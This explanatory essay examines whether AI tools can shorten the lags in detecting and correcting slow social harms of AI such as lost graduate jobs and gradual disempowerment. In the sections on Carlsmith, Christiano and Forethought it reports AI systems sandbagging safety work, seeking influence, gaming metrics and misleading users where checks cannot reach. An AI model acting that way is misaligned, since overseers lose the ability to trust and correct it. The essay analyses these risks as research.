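# Using AI to detect and correct the slow harms of AI

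## How slow social harms are noticed and corrected

Structural harm from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from the way many people and organizations adopt and rely on AI, with no single faulty system or culprit. Possible examples are lost jobs, weakened institutions and citizens with less say over decisions. Such harms can build up over years before anyone measures them. A society corrects one by changing a law, policy or practice to reduce harm already under way. This also takes time, because people have to notice the harm, work out its cause, agree on a remedy and wait for it to work. Optimists hope AI will speed up much of this process, because software can now read and compare far more material than any government office. Critics reply that a society that uses AI to check on AI may come to depend on the systems it needs to correct.

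### Sudden harm and slow harm

In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian. People could notice the harm without statistics because the crash had a date, a place and a victim. Investigators could also trace it step by step. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

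Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used this crash to question the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Career worries and market pressure had pushed the engineers towards the risk, they wrote, so even this accident had causes beyond the car. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which tests whether the harm would have been prevented if one person had behaved differently. That change could often have prevented much of the harm from an accident or a deliberate misuse, but it would leave a structural risk about the same. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask "what caused the slope to become so steep" than which event set it off. Their examples already included labour displacement, which could follow if AI makes it more attractive for firms to spend on machines than on wages.

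Entry-level hiring shows how a slow harm could go unnoticed. Suppose an accounting firm finds that its experienced staff can use an AI assistant to do the checking it used to give to graduates, so it advertises three graduate posts this year instead of five. The firm has broken no rules, the software works as intended, and nobody has been sacked. If thousands of firms do the same within a few years, a whole cohort of graduates will find it harder to start a career, and the applicants who hear nothing back can't tell why.

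Something like this may be under way in the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to study 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, those whose tasks AI can most readily do or speed up. They found that employment in this group was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer of these young workers, with dismissals explaining little of it. They found no economy-wide job loss and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause of the gap.

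Some structural harms would be fast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry, for instance, that AI could help states track one another's nuclear forces and so tempt them to strike first in a crisis. Slow harms are harder to see, and the largest of them, gradual disempowerment, is still a hypothesis. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

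### Four lags between harm and remedy

Economists worried about late remedies long before AI. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Friedman (1948) asked whether governments could smooth out booms and slumps by intervening at the right time. He divided the delay into three parts: the time between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. He argued that a late remedy can do damage. If a stimulus meant for a slump takes effect only once the recovery has begun, it feeds the next boom, and the government adds to the random disturbances in the economy.

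For slow harms from AI it helps to cut the delay into four, by splitting Friedman's recognition lag in two.

| Lag | Runs from | Until | Friedman's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | the start of a harm | someone in a position to act has evidence of it | recognition |
| Attribution lag | evidence of the harm | people know its cause well enough to choose a remedy | recognition |
| Decision lag | an established cause | an adopted remedy | action |
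| Implementation lag | an adopted remedy | its effect | effects |

The match is not exact, because Friedman counted the time spent printing new tax forms and informing taxpayers as part of the delay before action, while here it counts as implementation.

Friedman wanted tax receipts to fall and benefit payments to rise automatically whenever incomes dropped, which would cushion a slump whatever its cause. He recommended the scheme partly because it placed "minimum reliance on uncertain and untested knowledge". Few structural harms from AI can be corrected without knowing their cause. If firms are hiring fewer graduates because credit is expensive, lower interest rates should bring the jobs back, but if software now does the junior tasks, firms may just use the cheaper credit to buy more software. The evidence that reveals a harm rarely establishes its cause, so someone has to investigate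 further.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, first reported the gap in young people's employment in August 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested rival explanations in the full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and when they allow for interest rates or remote work, but it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the diverging trends began before ChatGPT. Whether AI is causing the gap therefore remains unsettled. A year after the first report, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". Ordinary people are even less able to identify the cause of such harms. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a study of what Reddit users write about AI, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note that individuals often struggle to connect society-wide harms with any particular AI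 product.

Attributing a harm to a cause does not require proof, though. The lag ends when people know enough to choose a remedy, and some remedies require very little knowledge of the cause. A subsidy for first jobs would help young workers whether interest rates or software had made it harder for them to get hired, so a legislature could adopt one today and accept that some of the money will be misdirected.

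Slow harm is hard to detect partly because averages hide it. Total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, so an official who watched only the total would have seen growth. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, national surveys either do not collect the necessary detail or lack the statistical precision to follow small groups such as young workers in exposed jobs. The detection lag also lasts until the evidence reaches an official, a union or an employer who can act on it, even though a graduate with two hundred unanswered applications may have suspected the trend long before.

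How long the decision takes depends on the policy instrument. Friedman observed that a central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, a tax change takes considerably longer, and changes in public spending are likely to take longest. Governments may also want to consult the public and analyse the responses before a minister decides. A UK government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, estimates that analysing one consultation by hand takes months and costs up to £100,000, and about 500 consultations run each year.

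Once adopted, a remedy still takes time to work. Friedman suspected that the quickest instruments to adopt are the slowest to take effect. He reasoned that government spending on goods and services employs people almost at once, while a change in the money supply has to work through interest rates and many private decisions. He admitted that this was largely conjecture, but he was more confident that legal or administrative reform could do little to shorten the delay between an action and its effects. The same limit applies to using AI, because faster analysis of the labour market does not shorten a three-year apprenticeship.

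### The response window

A slow remedy is tolerable if it arrives within the response window, the time from the start of a harm until it can no longer be reversed at acceptable cost. Conventional monitoring of ecosystems has long detected deterioration only after a critical threshold has passed, when recovery is often slow, expensive or infeasible, according to the 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Even methods designed to give warning can fail. The 2012 study *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* compared several and found that some gave no signal, or gave one too late for managers to intervene.

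Nobody knows how long the loss of entry-level jobs can continue before it is too late to correct. Senior staff start out as junior staff, so a profession that stops taking trainees in 2026 will be short of people with ten years' experience in 2036. It could still train new people then, but people will disagree about what cost is acceptable. The time left to act can also shrink while a government deliberates. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in human skills, and the loss of those skills makes automation more likely. In the extreme case, they argue, this leads to a loss of human influence that they call "effectively irreversible".

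The condition for timely correction is then simple to state:

detection lag + attribution lag + decision lag + implementation lag < response window

The lags add up, so shortening one of them shortens the total by only the same amount. A monitoring system that saves six months matters little where legislation takes six years, unless those six months bring the total inside the window. The implementation lag also sets a deadline. If a remedy needs four years to work and the window is ten years long, people have to notice the harm, explain it, argue about it and get a legislature to adopt the remedy by the end of year six. Where the implementation lag alone is longer than the window, early warning doesn't help, and the only option is to act before the harm starts.

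The condition assumes that each step waits for the one before, but governments do not have to work that way. They can draft several remedies while researchers still argue about the cause. Friedman noted that such advance planning removes the delay in deciding which taxes to change, but not the administrative delay that follows. Governments can also adopt remedies that take effect automatically. Unemployment insurance payments, for example, rise when people lose their jobs, without officials first having to recognise a recession. A legislature could in principle fund trainee posts in the same way, releasing money whenever employment of young workers in certain occupations falls below a set level. It would have to choose the occupations in advance, and might choose the wrong ones.

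Forecasting could also save time. Friedman pointed out that the recognition lag could be negative if someone accurately predicted the trouble. But he thought forecasters' record in 1948 was too poor to rely on, and preferred to assess current conditions promptly. A more modest aid is an early warning indicator, a measure that tends to change before the harm becomes large. Job advertisements for beginners might be one, since firms stop advertising before the number of young employees falls very far.

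Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good outcome. A government can act in time but choose the wrong remedy, and then the attribution lag starts again with less of the window left. The people harmed in the meantime lose out permanently, even if the harm to society as a whole can be reversed.

### Reading at a scale no staff could match

The hopeful argument rests mainly on language models, AI systems that have learned from an enormous quantity of writing to continue a text plausibly. Current ones can follow a written instruction such as "decide whether this post describes harm from an AI tool, and summarise it in two sentences". Older software could search for keywords, but it missed people who described the harm in words nobody had thought to list. Many copies of a language model can work at once, applying the same instruction to millions of texts. Rowe and colleagues had one of Google's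 small models classify about 5.75 million Reddit posts, and the computing for their entire analysis cost $3,514.92, not counting the researchers' time. A person who spent half a minute on each post would need about 48,000 hours, or some 25 years of full-time work.

Governments have begun to use the same ability on consultations, where it can affect the decision lag. In the UK, a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, according to the government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In a smaller trial with local planners in Cambridge, an AI tool cut the analysis of responses from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, according to the UK housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

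The UK government's headline comparison overstates Consult's accuracy relative to human experts. The government reports that the tool agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. The F1 score, a standard measure of agreement, gives a fairer comparison and a narrower lead. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. That is still a respectable result for a two-hour job. The government also says that the tool helped to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but it gives only the time the sorting took, not how much sooner the decision came.

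The water review also suggests how using AI to detect problems can create dependence on it. Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's results, or about a second and a half for each of the 50,000 responses, so they cannot have reread them all. The team went through the stakeholder submissions by hand but had to trust Consult for most of the rest. That may be sensible for sorting comments about water companies, but it is less comfortable when officials are looking for harm that comes from reliance on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that where AI does much of the work of government, human review of its decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". For slow harms, we therefore need to know both whether AI shortens the lags and how much it increases dependence on AI.

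## The case that AI can shorten correction

The people who argue that AI could speed up correction are mostly worried about AI. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, compares humanity to space travellers who open the airlock on an unknown planet and hope to find air. It proposes using today's AI to build tools for reasoning and reaching agreement before the door is opened. It doesn't promise that this would be enough, since progress could still be very fast and people could still disagree deeply about values, but it argues that society would be much better placed to notice and deal with problems.

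### Forecasts, scenarios and public records

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a companion piece on strategic awareness, describes three hypothetical tools. One would let people type a question about the future into a search box and get back a probability about as good as a superforecaster's, meaning someone with an unusually accurate record at predicting events. A student might ask whether accountancy will still offer her a career when she graduates. Her question is too vague for anyone to check the answer, so the software would turn it into several precise ones, such as how many trainee posts the largest firms will advertise in 2029. For each, it would look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence and estimate a probability. It would then explain the results, including how the precise questions might differ from what she had in mind, and could warn her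 about subjects on which its earlier forecasts had been poor.

Automated scenario planning would help people compare courses of action. A minister considering a subsidy for first jobs would describe the situation and the policy, and the software would identify the main actors, perhaps employers, universities and unions. A language model would play each actor, and a "game master" program would determine what their choices led to. After hundreds of runs, the minister could see how often each outcome occurred and which decisions had affected the result. Organisations that do scenario planning today usually need workshops and a lot of expert time.

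The other tool would automate open-source intelligence, which means using public records to work out what governments and companies are doing and why. Suppose a company says it has stopped hiring trainees because demand is weak. A reader could click on the statement and get a short report on the company's incentives, based on its financial disclosures and past behaviour. Investigative journalists already do this work, but it takes them so long that large organisations and intelligence agencies usually know more than the public.

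These tools would affect different lags. Forecasts could shorten the detection lag, and public records could help people establish a cause. Scenarios would mostly help with the decision, by letting a government compare remedies before adopting one.

Forethought's researchers also write that the better awareness these tools provide could help humanity steer away from failures like gradual disempowerment, "which without awareness are very difficult to notice and stop". They give the claim only one sentence, but it is plausible. People would lose influence through thousands of separate, reasonable decisions to hand a task to AI, and nobody has the job of tracking their combined effect. Noticing the trend would not be enough to stop it, though. A firm that can see where automation is leading may still automate because its competitors do.

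### What the argument assumes

No proponent lays out the argument step by step, but it can be pieced together from their writings. It has five premises, and a society can count on AI to help correct a slow harm in time only if all five hold for that harm.

1. Slow harms leave early traces in data. For this to be true, somebody has to record the right thing while the harm is still small, and let others see it. Employment meets the requirement fairly well. In an announcement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the chief economist of the payroll company ADP called its data "a near real-time view of how AI is reshaping work". Nothing like a payroll exists for influence over decisions. If officials used to accept an AI system's advice six times in ten and now accept it nine times in ten, only the office's own logs would show the change, and the office may not keep any. Forethought concedes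 that the situations in which analysis would be most valuable are often those in which the information is most hidden, and that automated scrutiny will give people more reason to choose carefully what they reveal.

2. AI finds these traces sooner than people would. This holds where the shortage is of people to read the evidence. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a talk from October 2025, the chief executive of a company that makes AI research tools says that machines are uniquely good at going through a long list and thinking carefully about each item. A model could therefore watch thousands of indicators that no government office has the staff to follow, but it can't speed up a survey that statisticians publish once a year. It must also avoid crying wolf. A system that checked 10,000 indicators every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce a hundred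 false alarms a month. Finding the cause of a real change is harder still. "Generating plausible theories is easy; knowing which is correct is hard", Forethought's researchers write. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, is more hopeful. Lukas Finnveden, who writes about preparing for advanced AI, observes that society can already agree on a question when the evidence is overwhelming, and he expects cheap AI investigators to produce evidence of that quality on much harder questions. For the gap in young people's employment, this might mean testing every rival explanation against every available data set, which three economists don't have time to do. It would not help if nobody had collected the data that could separate two of the explanations.

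3. Earlier evidence brings earlier decisions. Decision-makers have to use the tools, believe the results and want to act on them. Forethought's researchers expect governments and companies to be the main users at first, and point out that someone inside each organisation will have to risk their reputation to get a tool adopted. They also hope that once many people have access to similar analyses, it will become harder for anyone to manipulate the story. The record of human forecasting is discouraging. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden admits that it has not taken off, perhaps because good forecasting habits don't give an outsider enough of an advantage to beat experienced professionals, who are slow to change. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since people already score AI systems with numbers. Even so, a firm that saves money by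 not hiring trainees doesn't lose its reason to oppose a remedy because the evidence came a year sooner.

4. The gain outpaces the speed at which AI spreads harm. Suppose the four lags add up to nine years and the response window lasts ten. Tools that save two years bring the total down to seven. But if AI also makes the harm spread faster, so that the window shrinks to six years, the remedy now arrives a year too late, even though the tools did everything their makers promised. The time saved, plus any time there was to spare before, has to be greater than the time lost from the window. The Elicit talk puts the same worry in general terms, asking how our ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than our ability to change or destroy it. The speaker says he does not know whether it will.

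5. The tools can be trusted. They have to be accurate and honest about their uncertainty, and users need some way of telling which tools are. The Elicit talk proposes public tests, for instance of whether ChatGPT speaks more favourably of OpenAI, the company that makes it, than of its competitors, or whether the things a model calls 70% likely happen seven times out of ten. Forecasts suit this kind of test because events eventually prove them right or wrong. Scenarios are much harder to test. Nobody can check a story about 2030 until 2030, and a systematic bias in the game master would distort every run. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the researchers name two dangers, that tools could mislead people without anyone detecting it and that people could go on relying on a tool simply because they already do. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust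 the models not to be subtly biased, the reply was that "we'll partly find out as we go".

The argument looks stronger for some harms than for others. For entry-level jobs, researchers are already studying the available data, and governments have familiar remedies such as subsidies and training. The argument looks much weaker for the loss of human influence, because that loss is hard to measure and people would have to agree on what they were losing before they could choose a remedy.

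### Why build the tools before stronger AI

Finnveden's main reason for urgency is that collective reasoning, good or bad, may reinforce itself. He argues that people often choose the truth when someone presents the choice clearly enough, but that people who reason badly can't tell which methods lead to it. For example, a ministry that checks its forecasts against events will recognise a better forecasting tool, while one that relies on a chatbot that agrees with everything may never find out that it needs one. Finnveden warns that if society's reasoning gets bad enough, it may not recover on its own, because people would prefer to keep their mistaken views. He considers this argument plausible but not proven, and is more confident that AI will have a huge influence on how people learn things than that early choices will fix what kind of influence it has.

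A forum post, *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, takes the idea further. Its author suspects that once a society reasons well enough to see the value of reasoning better, it will keep investing in it. He thinks current AI could take us a long way towards that tipping point, because we use so little of what the models can already do. One commenter replied that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to bring unprecedented coordination and good sense, and it didn't. The author agreed that today's language models will by default make things both better and worse, but he thought AI had some advantages over the internet. For example, he thought it may be easier to steer because a few companies control it, and that their leaders worry more about catastrophe than the average head of a social media company. The internet is still the closest precedent for a technology that made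 information easy to get for almost everyone, so it is a strong reason not to assume that this cycle of improvement will start by itself.

Finnveden gives another reason to start soon, which he calls a veil of ignorance. On many controversial subjects, nobody yet knows which side AI analysis will favour. Employers and unions might therefore agree today to accept a particular forecasting system as a referee on trainee jobs, since each expects the evidence to support its side. Once the system has published a forecast, the side that dislikes it has a motive to call the method unreliable. Reputations also take years to earn, so an organisation that wants people to believe its warnings in 2030 needs a record of accurate ones by then.

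The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that the market will eventually supply most useful AI applications, but argues that extra effort might bring some forward by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by years. When AI is improving quickly, even a few months could decide whether a tool that reduces a risk arrives before the capability that creates that risk. The paper recommends practical work such as collecting training data, designing tests that developers will compete on, and making existing tools easier to use. This work is also politically attractive, because anyone can build a helpful tool without permission, while slowing down a harmful one usually takes agreement among many competitors.

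Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three orders in which AI might change the world. In the first, little changes until AI suddenly begins to improve itself, and societies face extremely powerful systems with the institutions they have now. In the second, AI transforms the economy first, making some people very rich and many others redundant, and governments struggle to keep up. In the third, which the researchers prefer, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, and societies then use those abilities to deal with what follows. They warn that this path could also go badly if the assistants people rely on manipulate them.

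It is hard to choose the order in which AI capabilities arrive. By September 2026 Anthropic was already saying that its own model led about a quarter of its AI research work, though it had used its models to make that assessment. Advisory tools may therefore not get much of a head start, and the societal uplift post acknowledges that its strategy fails if progress becomes really fast. Speed is somewhat less of a problem for slow harms, because tools for monitoring the job market or sorting complaints need no more than current models. The Elicit talk also says that its vision does not depend on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). For harder questions, Finnveden thinks it unclear whether AI good enough to analyse a new problem will, by default, arrive before or after the AI that causes it.

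The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a related strategy in his essay *AI for AI Safety* (2025). He is concerned with keeping powerful AI under human control, not with lost jobs or weakened institutions, but his reasoning about timing is similar. AI increasingly helps to develop more capable AI, and he wants people to direct enough of its work to safety research, risk assessment and restraining dangerous development for these efforts to keep up with AI's growing capabilities. He argues that the best time to do this is while AI systems can help a great deal but cannot yet overpower the people who use them. Even then, the strategy could fail if people cannot judge the quality of the AI's work, if the AI deliberately does worse work on safety than on other tasks, or if there is too little time or investment to use the opportunity before it passes.

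Proponents have answers to two practical objections. The first is that building any AI tool speeds up AI as a whole. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that an application such as negotiation software is too far from core AI research to make much difference, but accepts that automating research in one field could speed up research in others, and would count this as a drawback. The second objection is that companies will soon do the same work with far more money. The paper grants that this will often happen, and suggests concentrating on tools the market neglects or on moments when a short-lived lead would matter. Tools for finding slow harms may well be neglected, since the firms that profit from automation have little reason to pay for a system that tracks how many fewer trainees they hire.

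### The proponents' own doubts

Forethought's researchers call their strategic-awareness tools "double-edged swords" that could help unsavoury people as much as the rest of society, or more. A tool that helps a minister foresee the effects of a subsidy can also help someone find ways around the law. The researchers also worry that if spending more on computing keeps improving the answers, the richest users will have the best foresight and can use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. On balance they expect the tools to do more good than harm, but they describe this as a judgement call and suggest revisiting it.

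Their main safeguard is wide distribution. Finnveden adds that if the tools become powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need access at a similar time so that they can check one another. That will be difficult, because Forethought's researchers expect the tools to need large computing budgets and organisations to use them long before most individuals do. A large employer might run hundreds of scenarios to see how many junior posts it could cut without running short of senior staff, while the applicants, and perhaps their union, had nothing comparable. AI would then speed up the employer's planning without speeding up correction. The researchers hope the public will benefit indirectly, for instance through journalists who use the tools, as it already does from much expert research.

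They also fear that people who adopt the systems could trust the answers too much and make worse decisions as a result. Their remedy is to track where the systems perform well and badly, and to publish the results. This works best for questions that come up often, such as next month's employment figures, because a bad forecaster soon builds up a bad record. The researchers admit that past cases help least with some of the questions that matter most. Gradual disempowerment is one of them, since no society has yet lost its influence to machines, and a forecast of it could look just as precise as an employment forecast.

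## The case that correction would come to depend on AI

Even if AI finds some harms sooner, it could leave society worse at correcting them. Once everyone relies on AI to notice problems and suggest remedies, the older ways of doing both could fall out of use, and nobody might be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

### Getting what we can measure

An early version of the argument appears in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI that does what people want. He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. If she wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he'd like, trial and error won't work, because no quick result shows whether she has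 succeeded, so she has to understand the question. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, is trial and error on a vast scale, so Christiano expects it to improve the ability to persuade Bob more than the ability to help him.

A government could run into this as soon as it tried to correct a harm. Suppose it wants firms to train more beginners, so it rewards those that advertise more trainee posts. A firm asks its AI system for the cheapest way to earn the reward, and the system suggests advertising posts and leaving them empty. The number of advertisements, once a useful early warning indicator, no longer helps officials. This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes people using a metric to improve something, and pushing so hard on the metric that further effort becomes useless or harmful. Christiano's examples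 include police forces that hide their failures and suppress complaints, because complaints are easier to reduce than crime.

Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by noticing when a measure has gone wrong and choosing a better one. For example, if the government rewards firms for each trainee they hire, and firms start hiring trainees for only a fortnight, it could count only those who stay a year. But he expects this to become too hard for unaided human reasoning as society becomes more complex. Officials would then buy software to choose their targets, and would need a way to judge it, perhaps by the number of complaints they receive. But complaints may fall either because young people have found jobs or because they have given up complaining.

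Christiano also doubts that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people might vaguely sense it, but they would be getting richer for a time, and there would be reasonable arguments on both sides. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. The attribution lag might then never end, because people would never agree on what had gone wrong or why.

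The essay also considers AI systems that seek influence. Such a system might do well in training because behaving well is a good way to gain influence, so its developers could select it unintentionally. This danger is more dramatic than the slow harms discussed here, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often it would arise. But part of his reasoning applies to any use of AI as a monitor. He argues that people can suppress influence-seeking systems only while they understand the systems better than the systems understand them. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the monitors have to be AI as well, and if developers train them in much the same way, they may seek influence too.

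### When reviewers need AI to review AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well so far largely because these systems needed people. Citizens can steer a government deliberately, by voting or protesting, but they also steer it without trying, because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and in work, while one funded by oil has less need to listen to them.

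On this account, societies already have a way of correcting harm without monitoring. If a policy leaves young people out of work, the treasury collects less tax, which gives ministers a reason to act even if no one has established the cause. This is a little like the automatic remedies that Friedman recommended. If AI companies paid most of the tax, ministers would lose that incentive. Correcting the harm would then be much harder, because someone would have to notice it and persuade the government to care.

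AI would meanwhile make harms harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what existing laws mean. People can question a human official and hold her to account, but an AI system's decisions may be too complex for anyone to review without help, so they think human review of AI-run government "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". A parliamentary committee checking whether a law had worked might then be using AI to check AI's reading of a law that AI had drafted. They conclude that people's loss of influence may undermine the usual ways of correcting course and cause kinds of harm that people can't recognise in advance.

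Even a successful remedy can add to the dependence. Suppose automation takes away people's wages, and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues also share Christiano's concern about optimisation in *Position* (2025), the version of their paper they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that where an economy or a government already serves people badly, AI may make matters worse by pursuing the same ends more powerfully.

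They nevertheless ask for many of the tools that Forethought wants to build. They want someone to measure the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws are becoming, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. They call for early warning indicators of dangerous feedback between the economy, culture and the state. They also recommend investing in forecasting, such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a given policy. One of them works at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the team used Claude and ChatGPT to help write the paper.

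Both camps think the tools are worth having, but they disagree about how much else must be preserved alongside them. Kulveit and colleagues also want laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, and AI whose work people can understand without another AI to explain it. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to work only temporarily, because firms gain more by evading the rules as automation becomes more valuable. Firms could also game measures of human influence. A company that has to report how many of its decisions AI makes could pay a manager to click "approve" on each one and count them all as human.

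### Errors that hide themselves

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term fictional human oversight for cases where a reviewer is officially in charge but lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to disagree with the machine. They focus on failures that look like normal work, build up over time and are spread across many people and programs. Their most important claim is that such failures can be recursive, meaning that a system makes mistakes and also weakens the people and procedures that would have caught them.

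Suppose an office uses AI to assess 10,000 benefit claims a month. The AI gets 200 wrong and the staff who check its work catch 160, so 40 mistakes get through. The office then buys a better version that gets only 100 wrong, but by now the staff trust the AI and catch only 20, so 80 mistakes get through. Twice as many claimants are now affected, even though the AI makes half as many mistakes. The office's records give the impression that things have improved, because the number of mistakes staff correct each month has fallen from 160 to 20.

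Kasneci and Kasneci describe what happened to the staff as calibration debt, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. Every satisfactory answer encourages them to rely on it a little more, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this. The gap may become apparent only when a mistake matters a great deal. Paperwork can make things worse, because doubts often disappear when somebody turns an AI's shaky guess into a polished report, and the minister who reads it sees only the conclusion.

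Kasneci and Kasneci extend the idea to the information that everyone shares. AI systems increasingly learn from and search through text that other AI systems wrote, so mistakes in that text can later be used as evidence. They acknowledge that the research here is new and mixed, and they offer their paper as a perspective, without estimating how common these failures are. The evidence they cite is strongest for individuals, who often accept wrong advice from AI even when it comes with an explanation. It remains a hypothesis that carelessness among individuals could leave whole institutions unable to correct themselves.

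An office could at least test whether this was happening there. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the AI may be very good or the review may be a formality, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Managers could slip known errors into the pile and count how many the reviewers find. In the benefits example, this would have shown that reviewers were catching 20% of errors, down from 80%.

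### Wrong answers that people trust

Forethought worries that a tool could mislead people without anyone noticing, which it calls epistemic misalignment. This could happen without anyone intending it, because developers improve a tool by comparing its answers with the right ones, and for many questions they don't have the right ones. Developers can eventually check a forecast against events, but they can't easily check whether an explanation of why trainee hiring fell is illuminating or merely satisfying. If they train the tool on users' ratings instead, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. This would be another case of Goodhart's law, this time in the tools that people would use to catch other failures. Forethought adds that an AI system with aims of its own could mislead people deliberately wherever they couldn't check its answers.

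Paying people to judge every answer would help, but it costs proportionately more as AI takes over the rest of the development work. The cheap alternative is to let AI judge AI, and then something has to judge the judge. Forethought calls this a regress problem and asks how developers could make sure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink and don't compound. A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose developers train each new judge on the verdicts of the one before it. Then, roughly:

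next judge's error rate = share of old errors copied × current error rate + new errors

If the first judge is wrong 4% of the time, and each successor copies half of the old errors and adds one percentage point of its own, the error rate falls to 3%, then 2.5%, and settles near 2%. If each successor copies all the old errors, the rate rises by a point each time and reaches 14% after ten generations. To find out which is happening, developers need questions whose answers they know independently of the judges. Forecasting can supply such questions, but developers mostly have no independent answers to questions about what a society should value or whether it is losing something important. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution.

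Forethought's other main fear is trust lock-in, which can happen even if no one is fooled. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that other people have adopted, so an early tool can keep its place after better ones appear. Forethought imagines that someone with an agenda might build a tool that only appears neutral, but thinks it more likely that a mediocre product will arrive first and, for commercial reasons, promote itself and disparage its rivals. A ministry might know that its forecasting system was second-rate and keep it anyway, because all its staff knew how to use it and other departments expected its forecasts.

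Finnveden's advice to build a good reputation early relies on the same mechanism, which helps honest and dishonest forecasters alike. Forethought doesn't think careful developers should hold back because of this, since some tool will get the advantage of being first whatever they do. It proposes making tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Wealthy companies would probably build the best tools, and smaller organisations with fewer conflicts of interest could test them in public.

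### Four kinds of dependence

People who warn about "dependence on AI" can mean at least four things, some much worse than others. A useful example for comparing them is a labour ministry that wants to know whether employers' hiring software unfairly rejects young applicants.

The ministry might depend on AI in general. It receives millions of records, and only a language model can read them all. Refusing to use one also has a drawback. The legal scholar Hilary Allen argues in *Regulatory Innovation and Permission to Fail* (2023) that agencies have to develop new technology of their own to keep up with the industries they regulate. If the software failed, the ministry's work would slow down but not stop. Staff could read a random sample of 400 rejections and estimate the unfair share to within about five percentage points. They would miss rare problems and small groups of applicants, but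 the ministry could tolerate that loss for a while.

The ministry would be worse off if its monitor ran on the same model as the hiring software. If that model undervalued applicants who had spent a year out of school looking after a parent, the employers' software would reject them and the ministry's monitor would judge the rejections reasonable. An outage is obvious within minutes, but this error could go unnoticed for years. The ministry could protect itself by also using a second model, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

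A different model doesn't help much with dependence on a single company. If one company sells the employers their software and the ministry its monitor, and also holds the usage data, then whenever the findings become awkward it can raise the price, withdraw the monitor or decline to share the data, all without lying. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) is about propaganda made with generative AI, but it starts from an idea that applies here too, that shaping what a group knows is essentially making its decisions for it. The ministry can at least see who its supplier is and plan for a dispute, which it can't do with a blind spot in a model. But changing supplier could still take months or years, and the company could use lawyers to resist.

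The worst kind of dependence is relying on AI for skills that people no longer have. Suppose the last investigators who could judge a hiring decision without AI retired years ago. The ministry can still draw a sample of 400 rejections, but none of its staff can say which were unfair. If it buys a second model and the two disagree, nobody can tell which is right. A new supplier would be no easier to assess. The ministry has lost its means of escaping the other three kinds of dependence. Training new investigators would take years, and they would need someone to teach them.

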